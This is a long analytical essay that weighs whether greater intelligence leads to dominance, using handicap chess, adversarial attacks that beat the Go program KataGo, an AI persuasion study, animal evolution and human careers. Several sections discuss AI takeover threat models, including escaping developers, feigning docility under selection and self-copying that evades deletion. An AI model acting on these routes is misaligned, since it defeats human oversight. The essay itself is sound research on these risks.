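The post multiplies the odds "on an otherwise even game". The neuroscientist Erik Hoel considers an uneven game in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. He imagines a superintelligence a hundred times smarter than a human at every kind of problem people work on. In an ordinary game of chess, the best human player could at most hope for a draw against it. But if it had only its king and pawns, Hoel says, even he could beat it, though he isn't a practised player, by trading pieces until it had nothing left.

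Hoel thinks a much smaller handicap would be enough in more complex games. In StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources and build armies, he guesses that a 30-second head start would probably let great human players win consistently. He compares conquering the world to a StarCraft game that no strategy could win, in which the superintelligence starts with a single drone while humanity's bases already cover the map.

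The chess example is enough to refute the contest claim as a strict law, since even the claim's defenders would probably expect the player with only a king and pawns to lose. Hoel's other examples are weaker. He reports no StarCraft games with a delayed start, and the comparison with a lone drone assumes that an AI system would begin with almost nothing. One reader of the essay replied that people are more likely to hand over their decisions to AI systems voluntarily, in which case humanity would be the side at a disadvantage.

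Hoel and the LessWrong post could both be right, since one describes a huge handicap and the other describes none. The important question is how large a handicap skill can overcome, and chess players have collected a good deal of evidence on it.

### Chess without a queen

The volunteer project Leela Chess Zero built Leela, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. Ordinary versions played poorly with missing pieces. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), Leela seemed to "hallucinate" missing bishops back onto the board. The volunteers therefore trained special networks on games in which the side with fewer pieces was the stronger player.

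Unlike a normal chess program, these networks avoid even exchanges and steer towards complicated positions, in which people make more mistakes. They avoid exchanges because a given deficit matters less when there are many pieces on the board. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps run the project, explains in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) that it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4.

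The special training made a large difference. Komodo Dragon, another strong program, had started without a knight in three matches against grandmasters, winning 3 games, drawing 8 and losing 10. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes an unofficial match with the same handicap in which Leela won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman.

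In 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, played three matches against Leela. He drew the match in which Leela had no queen, played at "bullet" speed (usually about a minute per player for the whole game). He lost the other two. Kaufman writes that Nakamura had expected Leela's missing rook to help him more than it did. The table gives Leela's share of the points in these and other contests, with the time in minutes per player plus seconds per move.

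| Opponents | Leela's handicap | Time | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenderman, 2024 | Knight | 15 + 10 | 83% |
| Nakamura, 2025 | Knight | Blitz | 88% |
| Nakamura, 2025 | Rook | 3 + 2 | 68% |
| Grandmasters in the world top 50, 2025 | Rook | Mostly 3 + 2 | 75% |
| Players in Jerusalem, 2025 | Rook | 90 + 30 | 71% |
| Nakamura, 2025 | Queen | Bullet | 50% |
| Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | Queen for a knight | 3 + 1 | 41% |

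Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a challenge in which Leela played without its queen and its opponents without one knight. It offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. Several grandmasters failed before Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, won by 20 points to 14 after a losing first day. The next best result was that of international master Felix Xie, who lost by 25 to 32. Even with such a large advantage, players needed more than 70 moves on average to beat Leela.

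Most of these games were very fast, and people play much worse when they have to hurry, so the Jerusalem event is the most informative. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports on 31 games in which the human players had an extra rook and an hour and a half each. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to twelve games at once on a home computer. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. By Elo's formula, a score of 71% corresponds to a lead of about 155 points. The opponents' average rating was 2166, so Leela without a rook performed like a player rated 2321. The opponents were young and probably stronger than their ratings.

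The players who beat Leela had to be very precise. The website's accuracy score compares a player's moves with those of a strong program. Nobody won with a score below 97%, and some players lost with more than 90%. Leela would gradually reduce its disadvantage until one serious mistake by its opponent made the game close.

People could take back much of Leela's advantage by thinking for longer. Against top-50 grandmasters at blitz speed, Leela without a rook performed at about 2909, nearly 600 points above its result in Jerusalem. By comparison, the same report estimates that giving up a rook instead of a knight costs Leela only 200 points in slow games, where it is an even match for a player of about 2600 when it lacks a knight and about 2400 when it lacks a rook.

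### What is a knight worth?

If each missing piece lowered a player's strength by a fixed number of Elo points, one could calculate how much material offsets a given gap in skill. In 2024 the Leela Chess Zero project suggested a rule of thumb of about 70 Elo points for each point of material, counting a knight as 3, a rook as 4.6 and a queen as 9. By that rule, playing without a queen instead of a knight would lower Leela's strength by about 420 more Elo points.

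The rule isn't very reliable. Playing without a queen is one knight harder than playing without a queen against an opponent who lacks a knight. That knight should be worth about 210 points, but the same post puts the gap between Leela's results at more than 400. The first missing piece also seems to lower Leela's rating much more than later ones do. Computer rating lists place the best programs above 3500 in even games. These ratings come from games between programs, so they aren't strictly comparable with human ratings, but taken at face value, they imply that playing without a knight lowers Leela's rating by about 900 points in slow games.

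The value of an extra knight depends on the players' skill. An extra knight at the start would almost certainly decide every game between perfect players, but it hardly matters between beginners, who regularly leave their pieces where the opponent can take them. So no single exchange rate between material and skill can hold for all players.

These results support Hoel's view that a large enough handicap defeats any player, but they count against his suggestion that small ones usually do. A rook is a large share of a side's material, yet most masters couldn't hold on to the advantage. The results also show that the argument that ratings multiply into near-certain victory leaves out starting advantages. The titled players in Jerusalem would have had almost no chance against Leela in an even game, but with an extra rook they won 3 of their 17 games and drew 5.

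### A blind spot in Go

Researchers have made a far better player lose at Go from an equal start, unlike in handicap chess, where the better player starts with less. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to surround territory and capture the other's stones by enclosing them. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, is much better than any human professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo.

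The attacking program played a great many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's internal settings. The first version got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. When the researchers changed KataGo's rules for passing, this method stopped working, and they trained another attacker.

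The new attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then surrounded it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the whole ring. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions before each move, which is more than enough for superhuman play. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

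The attacking program beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but the attacker is otherwise a very poor player that even human amateurs beat easily. Elo ratings can't describe this circle, because they give each player a single number and the player with the higher number should always be the favourite.

Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and a strong amateur, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games. Without computer help, he then won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would normally beat any opponent, human or machine. Other people have since used the trick against several other leading programs.

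This is strong evidence that better players can still have weaknesses. KataGo had trained on a vast number of games, but only against versions of itself, which never played so clumsily. Many Go enthusiasts had also used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited this weakness.

Repairing the weakness has been difficult. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small fraction of its training games from positions with a threatened ring. The original attacker lost all 50 games against one of the improved networks, but after further training it won 47% of games against the same network, even when that network searched more. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this repair on later networks, along with two other defenses. For one, the researchers alternately trained an attacker and repaired the defender over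 nine rounds. For the other, they built a new Go program with a different type of neural network. They then trained new attackers, which had the following success against defenders that examined about 65,000 positions per move.

| Repair | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| Training on positions with a threatened ring, up to May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 42% |
| A different type of network | 78% |

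All three attackers used some form of the ring trick. People handle the variations easily, but the repaired programs did not. Another attacker used a different trick against a KataGo network from December 2023, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason.

The repairs made attacks harder, and so did more search. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research by the organisation FAR.AI, reports that one attacker's wins fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched sixteen times as many positions. Tseng and colleagues also found that it took few resources to defend against any attack that stayed the same. But someone could always train a new attack, often with a small fraction of the computing power used to train the defender.

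People might be able to beat a much more capable AI system this way, but they would need similar conditions. The researchers could run a copy of KataGo as often as they liked, and it didn't learn from its losses during play. A person who lost a game to the ring trick would watch for it next time, and so might an AI system that learned from experience. A system that had escaped its developers' control might not leave them a current copy to practise on. It could also look for the many blind spots that people have.

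### Persuasion

An AI system that can talk people into helping it could gain allies and resources. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI systems and skilled people persuade others. The preprint, first posted in June 2026 and since revised, describes four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, online participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI system that argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

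The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another group was roughly the top tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament. A third was made up of professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, most of whom had already had thousands of conversations. The table shows how many points each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved it.

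| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | AI systems' lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised for two four-hour sessions against an AI system that had beaten them. They could see how it would have replied at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Hackenburg and colleagues found no convincing evidence that any of the 275 people in these two experiments was more persuasive than the AI systems.

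When the researchers made the AI systems write about as slowly and briefly as people, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write an average of 54 words, while the AI systems had produced 294 words in under a second. An AI system made about 37 factual claims in a conversation without the limits and about 12 with them. Conversations with more claims tended to change people's minds more, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

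Whether this advantage counts as intelligence is debatable. Fast writing looks more like a material resource, as if one side had six debaters and the other had one. But finding 294 relevant words in under a second also requires fast thinking, which most people would call a sign of intelligence. The limited systems' tie with champion debaters is impressive either way. The cause of the advantage may not matter much to the person talking with the system.

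In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with an AI system or a canvasser. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a control conversation, canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI system by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

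These results fall far short of dominance. Among participants who opposed a proposal at first, 48% supported it after talking with an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the various groups of people. That could easily decide a close vote, but about half of the opponents still weren't persuaded. The participants had also agreed to talk with a stranger for pay, and no rival persuader argued the other side. An AI system trying to win over a country would have to reach people who would rather do something else, and its opponents could answer it. But it might have far more than 14 minutes with each person, and Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would make the effects last.

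### What games leave out

Leela and KataGo had a huge amount of practice at the exact contest they were playing. By December 2025, the Leela programs that play with missing pieces had completed more than a million games on the website Lichess, and the volunteers could use the results to adjust them. An AI system could rehearse parts of a takeover, such as breaking into computers or persuading people, but it couldn't practise a whole takeover a million times in the real world, and humanity couldn't practise defending itself against one.

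Chess also has fixed rules. One of the Jerusalem games, which Leela started without its knights, ended when Leela's computer crashed, and the tournament counted the game as a draw. In a real conflict, switching off the opponent's computer would win. The lack of rules could also help an AI system. A chess player can't buy extra pieces during a game, but an AI system that began with few resources might be able to acquire more before anyone treated it as an opponent.

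Both players can see the whole board in chess and Go, so neither can hide an army or pretend to be an ally. In a real conflict, secrecy could help an AI system prepare an attack without warning. It could also help people, who might have a hidden off switch or backup communication system that makes even a brilliant plan fail.

Finally, these games don't let the weaker side bring in more forces. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by voting. They had more advice than a single player would, but still only the usual sixteen pieces. In a war, each new ally can bring soldiers, factories and power stations. An AI system could also gain allies, including copies of itself.

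## Evidence from other species and from evolution

Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet people decide whether gorillas survive. Writers on AI takeover use this example more than any other, and Stuart Russell calls the worry behind it the "gorilla problem". Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, draws the usual conclusion that, because our cognitive abilities made us the dominant species, AI systems that surpass us in every cognitive domain may disempower us as we have other animals. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reject much of Hendrycks's reasoning but agree that intelligence, especially the collective kind, explains human dominance. They note that people and their livestock make up more than 96% of the total weight of the world's mammals.

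The gorilla example is good evidence that intelligence can bring dominance. But it is a single case, and people also differ from gorillas in having language, hands that are better at making tools, and a population of eight billion. If greater intelligence always brought success, other animals should show the same pattern.

### Flies and fish bred to be cleverer

Biologists can test this directly by breeding animals for better learning and seeing how they fare. In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) let flies lay eggs on two fruit jellies, one of which contained bitter quinine. Some hours later they offered both jellies without quinine and bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the jelly that had never been bitter, so flies that remembered the bad taste left more descendants. The researchers switched the bitter fruit each generation,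 so an inborn dislike of one fruit didn't help. From about the fifteenth of 51 generations, the flies were clearly better at avoiding the jelly that had been bitter.

Better learning came with disadvantages for these flies. Their larvae did worse than those of unselected flies when competing for scarce food, even though the competition involved no learning. Crossing different lines didn't remove the handicap, so inbreeding wasn't the cause. The adults' lifespans were also about 15% shorter. *Learning Ability and Longevity* (Burger, Kolss and colleagues, 2008) found the same trade-off in flies bred for long life, which learned almost 40% less well when young, though the difference disappeared with age. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (Kolss and Kawecki, 2008) found that flies that had adapted to poor food had become worse at learning.

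Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for brain size. Weighing a guppy's brain requires killing the fish, so they let 75 pairs in each of three populations breed first, then killed the parents and compared each brain with the usual size for a fish of that length. In each population, they bred one line from the offspring of the largest-brained parents and another from the offspring of the smallest-brained. Brain size differed between the large-brained and small-brained lines by 9% after two generations and by about 15% after five.

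*A larger brain confers a benefit* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) reports that large-brained female fish did better in a test of telling small numbers of symbols apart, and that large-brained males learned their way through a maze faster. But the large-brained fish had smaller guts, and their first broods were about 19% smaller. Whether the benefits of a larger brain made up for these disadvantages depended on where the fish lived. In artificial streams with a predatory fish, large-brained females survived about 13.5% better than small-brained ones, but large-brained males survived no better than small-brained males.

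It is also unclear how much cleverer these fish are. The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe disputed that the first test showed better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that brain size did not predict how 96 females learned in a later task where the rewarded choice kept switching.

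The disadvantages of fast learning vary between species. *What are the costs of learning?* reports that parasitic wasps bred for fast learning lived as long and were as fertile as others. Their learning gradually returned to normal once the researchers stopped selecting for it, which suggests a small disadvantage. Faster learning also may not help animals survive, since *The quick are the dead* reports that pheasants that were slower to reverse a learned association survived longer in the wild.

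Flies evidently had the genes to become better learners within a year or two of breeding, but natural selection had not produced that improvement. Better learning is only one of several traits that help a fly, and its drawbacks can outweigh its benefits. An AI system doesn't have to grow its own brain from scarce food, so those particular drawbacks don't apply to it. But somebody still has to pay for its chips and electricity, and a company that needs to sort a million emails may well choose a small, cheap model over a more capable one.

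### Brain size in the wild

In 2005 Daniel Sol and colleagues examined more than 600 cases in which people had released a bird species somewhere it didn't live before, and found that species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves. Later research found the same tendency in mammals. It also holds for reptiles and amphibians in six of the world's seven biogeographic regions, according to *Smart Moves*. In the seventh, Australasia, smaller-brained species did better, possibly because food is scarce there and a large brain uses a lot of energy.

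Larger brains also seem to help where conditions change. Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016), in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, compared over 1,200 species and found larger brains in those whose surroundings vary more. But some birds, such as grouse, live in such places all year with small brains (*Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*).

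Studies of extinction seem to contradict each other. In 2016 Alejandro Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues compared 474 living mammal species and found that large-brained ones were more vulnerable to extinction. The effect was indirect in most groups. Large-brained species have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters, so their populations recover slowly from losses.

A female orangutan, for example, gives birth about once every eight years, so a thousand adult females have about 125 young a year, while a thousand female rats can have 70 in a day. Roughly 62 of the young orangutans are female, and not all of those grow up. If hunters and loggers kill 70 adult females a year, the population will shrink however clever the survivors are.

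A large brain can help a species settle in a new country and still leave it vulnerable at home, because flexible behaviour helps an animal find unfamiliar food and shelter but doesn't help much against guns and chainsaws. However, *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* found the opposite pattern in the wave of extinctions that began before the last ice age ended. Mammals that died out had smaller brains than surviving relatives of similar size, and slow breeding did not cancel the advantage of a larger brain. The least adaptable species may have disappeared in that period, which would leave them out of any comparison of mammals alive today.

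All these comparisons use brain size as a rough proxy for intelligence, and they measure survival, which is much less than dominance. A sparrow can settle in a new country without controlling the other animals there. Chimpanzees are among the most intelligent animals and are endangered, while chickens number more than twenty billion because people raise them for food.

### Brains or culture

People have had brains about as large as ours for at least 200,000 years, but they took up farming only about 12,000 years ago and built the first practical steam engines about 300 years ago. Human power over other species has grown enormously since farming began, without the human brain getting any larger.

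Pinker explains human success by the "cognitive niche", an idea he took from Tooby and the anthropologist Irven DeVore. People work out cause and effect, and they use language to share what they learn and to cooperate. A hunter can invent a new trap in an afternoon, while deer would need many generations to evolve a defence against it.

The anthropologists Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich argued in 2011 that no individual is clever enough to invent what people need to survive in most places. People depend on cumulative culture, the techniques that each generation learns from the last and slightly improves. Henrich's examples include the European explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of supplies in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where people had lived for thousands of years. They tried to live on a fern called nardoo, but didn't prepare it as the local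 people did. Raw or badly prepared nardoo destroys vitamin B1, and both men died.

In a 2019 experiment by Maxime Derex, Boyd and colleagues, people moved weights along the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a track faster. Each person in a chain of five passed their last results to the next. The wheels became faster along the chain, but the participants' understanding of what made them faster did not improve. So the kind of causal reasoning Pinker describes isn't always necessary for technical progress, though it is hard to see how anyone could have built a nuclear reactor without it.

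Henrich showed in a 2004 model how much culture can depend on numbers. Everyone in a group of $N$ people tries to copy its most skilful member. Most copies fall short, but a few turn out better than the original, and the next generation copies the best of those. The average change in skill per generation is

$$\Delta \bar z = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N),$$

where $\alpha$ is how far a typical copy falls short and $\beta$ measures how much copies vary. If $\alpha$ is 7 and $\beta$ is 1, a group of 500 loses 0.2 units of skill per generation and a group of 1,000 gains 0.5, though their members are equally intelligent. The break-even size is about 620. If the learners were bright enough to reduce $\alpha$ to 6, about 230 would be enough. Intelligence and numbers can therefore stand in for each other. Archaeologists dispute how well the model fits the history of real tools.

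Boyd and Henrich's explanation still gives intelligence a role. Chimpanzees also learn from each other, but they accumulate very little knowledge. In tests published in 2007, two-year-old children were about as good as chimpanzees at reasoning about space, quantities and causes, but much better at learning by watching. So something in the human brain does account for our power over gorillas, but it seems to work largely by letting people use what others have found out, and a single human without that knowledge would be no great threat to a gorilla.

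This cultural explanation could favour AI systems. Large language models already learn from much of what people have written. A program can also be copied exactly, which reduces $\alpha$ to zero in Henrich's formula, so a single learner is enough to keep a skill alive. Hendrycks adds that people can maintain only 100 to 200 meaningful relationships, while an AI system might exchange information with millions of others. He also estimates that computer hardware runs at least a million times faster than neurons. If an AI system thought that much faster than a person, it would do more than 11 days of human thinking every second.

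Exact copies of an AI system share its blind spots, so a trick like the one that beat the Go program KataGo could work on all of them. Human culture includes farms, mines and power stations as well as knowledge. AI systems could copy the knowledge in minutes, but they would have to take over the equipment or persuade people to build more of it.

### The Neanderthals

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia until about 40,000 years ago. Modern humans spread into their lands and replaced them, after some interbreeding. Neanderthal brains were as large as ours, but brain size is only a rough guide to intelligence and their brains had a different shape, so the newcomers may have been more intelligent. There are other explanations for the replacement, such as the Neanderthals' small and inbred population.

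In 2017 Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman showed that modern humans needn't have had any advantage over the Neanderthals to replace them. Suppose that Europe has room for 100 bands, and that whenever one dies out, a randomly chosen neighbouring band, modern or Neanderthal, takes its place. If modern humans keep arriving from Africa and no Neanderthals arrive from anywhere, all 100 bands will sooner or later be modern. The Neanderthals may gain ground for a while, but once their last band has gone, no others can replace it. The model doesn't prove that this happened, but it does mean that the disappearance of the Neanderthals can't serve as proof that the more intelligent species won.

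### Mosquitoes and microbes

Human control over other species is also patchier than the gorilla example suggests. Mosquitoes still spread malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year. Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that smallpox is the only human disease people have eradicated.

Bacteria can survive people's efforts to kill them, without understanding any chemistry, because they are numerous and divide quickly. If a particular change to one letter of DNA makes a bacterium resistant to an antibiotic, and the change occurs once in every ten billion copies, a trillion bacteria will produce it about 100 times in each round of division, which can take as little as twenty minutes. The antibiotic then kills the other bacteria, which leaves more food for the resistant ones.

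Mosquitoes and microbes show that a species with almost no intelligence can avoid being dominated by a highly intelligent one, though they don't dominate people either. This offers people little reassurance about AI, because humans reproduce slowly, like gorillas, while software can multiply faster than bacteria and might also be able to plan.

### The competitive exclusion principle

An ecological principle that many textbooks call a law seems to support the selection claim, that competition must put the more intelligent in control. In the 1930s the Russian biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, on a fixed supply of food. Each did well alone, but when he put them in the same tubes, one always died out. The competitive exclusion principle generalises this result: two species that depend on exactly the same limited resource cannot coexist indefinitely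 in constant conditions.

Alfred Lotka and the Italian mathematician Vito Volterra had described such competition with the equations

$$\frac{dN_1}{dt} = r_1 N_1\left(1 - \frac{N_1 + a_{12}N_2}{K_1}\right), \qquad \frac{dN_2}{dt} = r_2 N_2\left(1 - \frac{N_2 + a_{21}N_1}{K_2}\right).$$

Here $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the sizes of the two populations, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their growth rates when uncrowded, and $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the largest populations the habitat can support when each species lives there alone. The number $a_{12}$ measures how much a member of species 2 slows the growth of species 1, compared with a member of species 1, and $a_{21}$ measures the reverse. Suppose $K_1$ is 1,000 and $K_2$ is 900. The result depends on how strongly the species compete.

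| Effect on the other species ($a_{12} = a_{21}$) | Final size of species 1 | Final size of species 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (identical needs) | 1,000 | 0 |
| 0.5 (needs partly overlap) | 733 | 533 |
| 2 (each harms the other more than itself) | 1,000 or 0 | 0 or 900 |

When two species have identical needs, a slight advantage is enough for one to eliminate the other, but both survive if their needs partly differ. Gause saw both survive in a different pair of *Paramecium* species, where one fed mainly near the surface and the other near the bottom. In the last row, the winner is usually the species that starts with a large enough lead in numbers, even if it is the weaker one.

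Real habitats seldom meet the conditions for exclusion. Dozens of species of plankton live in the same water on the same few nutrients, which the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson called a paradox in 1961. A changing environment or predators can prevent any one species from winning. When Robert Paine removed the starfish from a stretch of shore in Washington State in the 1960s, mussels crowded out their neighbours and the number of species he was tracking fell from 15 to 8.

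Competitive exclusion is close to a strict law within its conditions, but intelligence doesn't appear in it. The winner is the species that can keep growing when resources are too scarce for the other to grow, and one of Gause's single-celled animals, which have no brains, could do that. The principle would apply to people and AI systems only if they depended on the same scarce resources. Both use land, energy and money, but people also need food and clean air, which AI systems could do without. That difference might allow both to survive, but it might also mean that AI systems have no reason to keep the air clean.

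### Would natural selection favour selfish AI?

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes the most developed case that evolution will put AI systems in charge. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three because companies build many different models, base new ones on old ones, and copy successful designs more often.

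Hendrycks then argues that selection will favour selfish AI systems, meaning those whose behaviour helps them spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend this. He imagines one company that tells its AI system not to break the law and another that tells its system not to get caught breaking it. The second system has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and other companies will copy it. Likewise, a system that is hard to switch off will outlast one that is easy to. Hendrycks thinks that competition will push companies and armies to hand such systems more and more decisions, though he allows that unprecedented global coordination could prevent this.

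His definition of selfishness is very broad. An AI system that leaves a worker jobless can count as selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, says the same of a system that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable AI. Much of this behaviour involves no wish for power, so predicting that AI will be selfish in this sense doesn't amount to predicting that it will try to rule.

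The direction of selection is the weak point in the argument. Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, a general formula for evolution, which for exact copying reduces to

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}.$$

Here $z$ is a trait, $w$ is the number of copies an individual leaves, and $\bar z$ and $\bar w$ are their averages. The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. Suppose half of a group of AI systems would break the law if they could get away with it. If customers copy each lawbreaker three times and each law-abiding system once, the lawbreakers' share rises from 50% to 75%. If customers prefer law-abiding systems by the same margin, it falls to 25%. The equation holds in both cases, so we can't use it to predict which will happen.

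Boudry and Friederich build their reply on this point. Dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions as well as life in the wild does, but breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. In the wild nobody does, and animals that look after themselves leave more young. People decide which AI systems to train, release and copy, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. They therefore consider AI systems domesticated, and expect developers to weed out those that show signs of deceit or a hunger for dominance.

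They add that domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since people breed fighting dogs and armies may want lethal AI. They also discuss whether market competition would weaken safety standards, and point out that aviation became safer under competition because passengers avoid dangerous airlines. They acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Engineers understand how aeroplanes fail, but the makers of an AI system don't understand much of what happens inside it.

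An AI system might also see through the selection process and pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich answer that this explanation is circular, because a system would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish. That is a fair reply to a purely evolutionary argument, but instrumental convergence could also give a system a motive to pretend. They don't rule this out, but leave it aside because it wouldn't be Darwinian evolution.

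The dispute continued in 2026, when two evolutionary biologists and a computer scientist warned of AI systems that could evolve by themselves. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. It argues that the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring even in breeder scenarios, because farmers select for traits like milk or wool, which don't make animals harder to control, while developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, the trait that lets people control farm animals. Boudry replied that decades of selection have made chess programs far better than people at chess without making them harder to control. This is weak evidence, since chess programs have no goals beyond the game.

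Boudry accepts that some AI systems will probably "go feral" one day, meaning they will copy themselves without human supervision. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this could happen soon (*Reply to Boudry*, 2026). They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Once such copies varied and competed, attempts to delete them would favour the copies best at escaping, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Rana and Singh object that regulators can't act on the difference between breeding and open evolution until someone can measure when a system has crossed from one to the other (*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, 2026).

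Boudry expects a long arms race instead of a catastrophe. Computer viruses and security software have adapted to each other for decades without either side winning for good, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He acknowledges that our ancestors drove many large mammals to extinction, but argues that those animals had no clever allies, whereas people would have tame AI systems on their side. That defence depends on the tame systems staying loyal and being about as capable as the feral ones.

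## Evidence from human societies and conquests

Sweden has unusually good records of people's intelligence and power. For decades its armed forces tested the intelligence of nearly every young man at about eighteen, and researchers have matched the scores with the men's later careers. If intelligence largely decided who gets power, the most powerful men should be among the highest scorers.

### Chief executives and politicians

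The conscripts took a written test of reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. A psychologist also interviewed them and scored qualities such as emotional stability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer compared 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978, of whom about 26,000 ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The table shows how the median chief executive of a large company (at least $1.3 billion in assets) ranked in the population.

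| | Share of the population he outranked |
|---|---|
| Written test | 83% |
| Interview | 92% |
| Height | 74% |
| All three combined | 95% |
| Income | 99.9% |

About one man in six therefore did better on the written test than the typical head of a large company. The interview best predicted who would become a chief executive, with a weight of 58% in the combined score, against 31% for the test and 12% for height. Together, the three traits accounted for only about a tenth of the extra pay that heads of large companies received.

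High intelligence still improved a man's chances considerably. About 17% of these chief executives had the top test score, compared with 4% of all men. But of the roughly 50,000 men in the sample with that score, only about 150 ran a large company. Many of the others had no wish to run one, but that can't be the whole explanation. For every large-company chief executive, Adams and colleagues found more than a hundred men who worked as managers and had a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief executive, but never got such a job.

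Politicians show a similar pattern. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, used the same military tests and found that mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man and members of parliament 0.84, or about 10 and 13 points on the usual IQ scale. Doctors scored higher than either group. Mayors had a lower average than members of parliament, even though Swedes commonly regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member.

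The politicians also scored well above their own brothers. That gap was about 70% as large as their lead over the general population, so coming from a privileged family doesn't explain most of the lead. Ability seems to help people into office, at least in a stable democracy where parties choose the candidates. A study of warlords might give a different result.

### Top earners

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared 59,000 Swedish men's cognitive test scores at 18 or 19 with their earnings between the ages of 35 and 45, as CORDIS's *Do you make much more money than others because you're smarter?* explains. Average scores rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, or an IQ of about 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

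Such a plateau means that a man who earns €200,000 is likely to have about the same score as one who earns €100,000. Extra intelligence may still be useful to him. If a few very high incomes come from luck or family connections, the top earners will include many men of middling ability, even if more ability would raise anyone's pay. One of the researchers told the University of Amsterdam (2023) that luck and social background probably play a large part.

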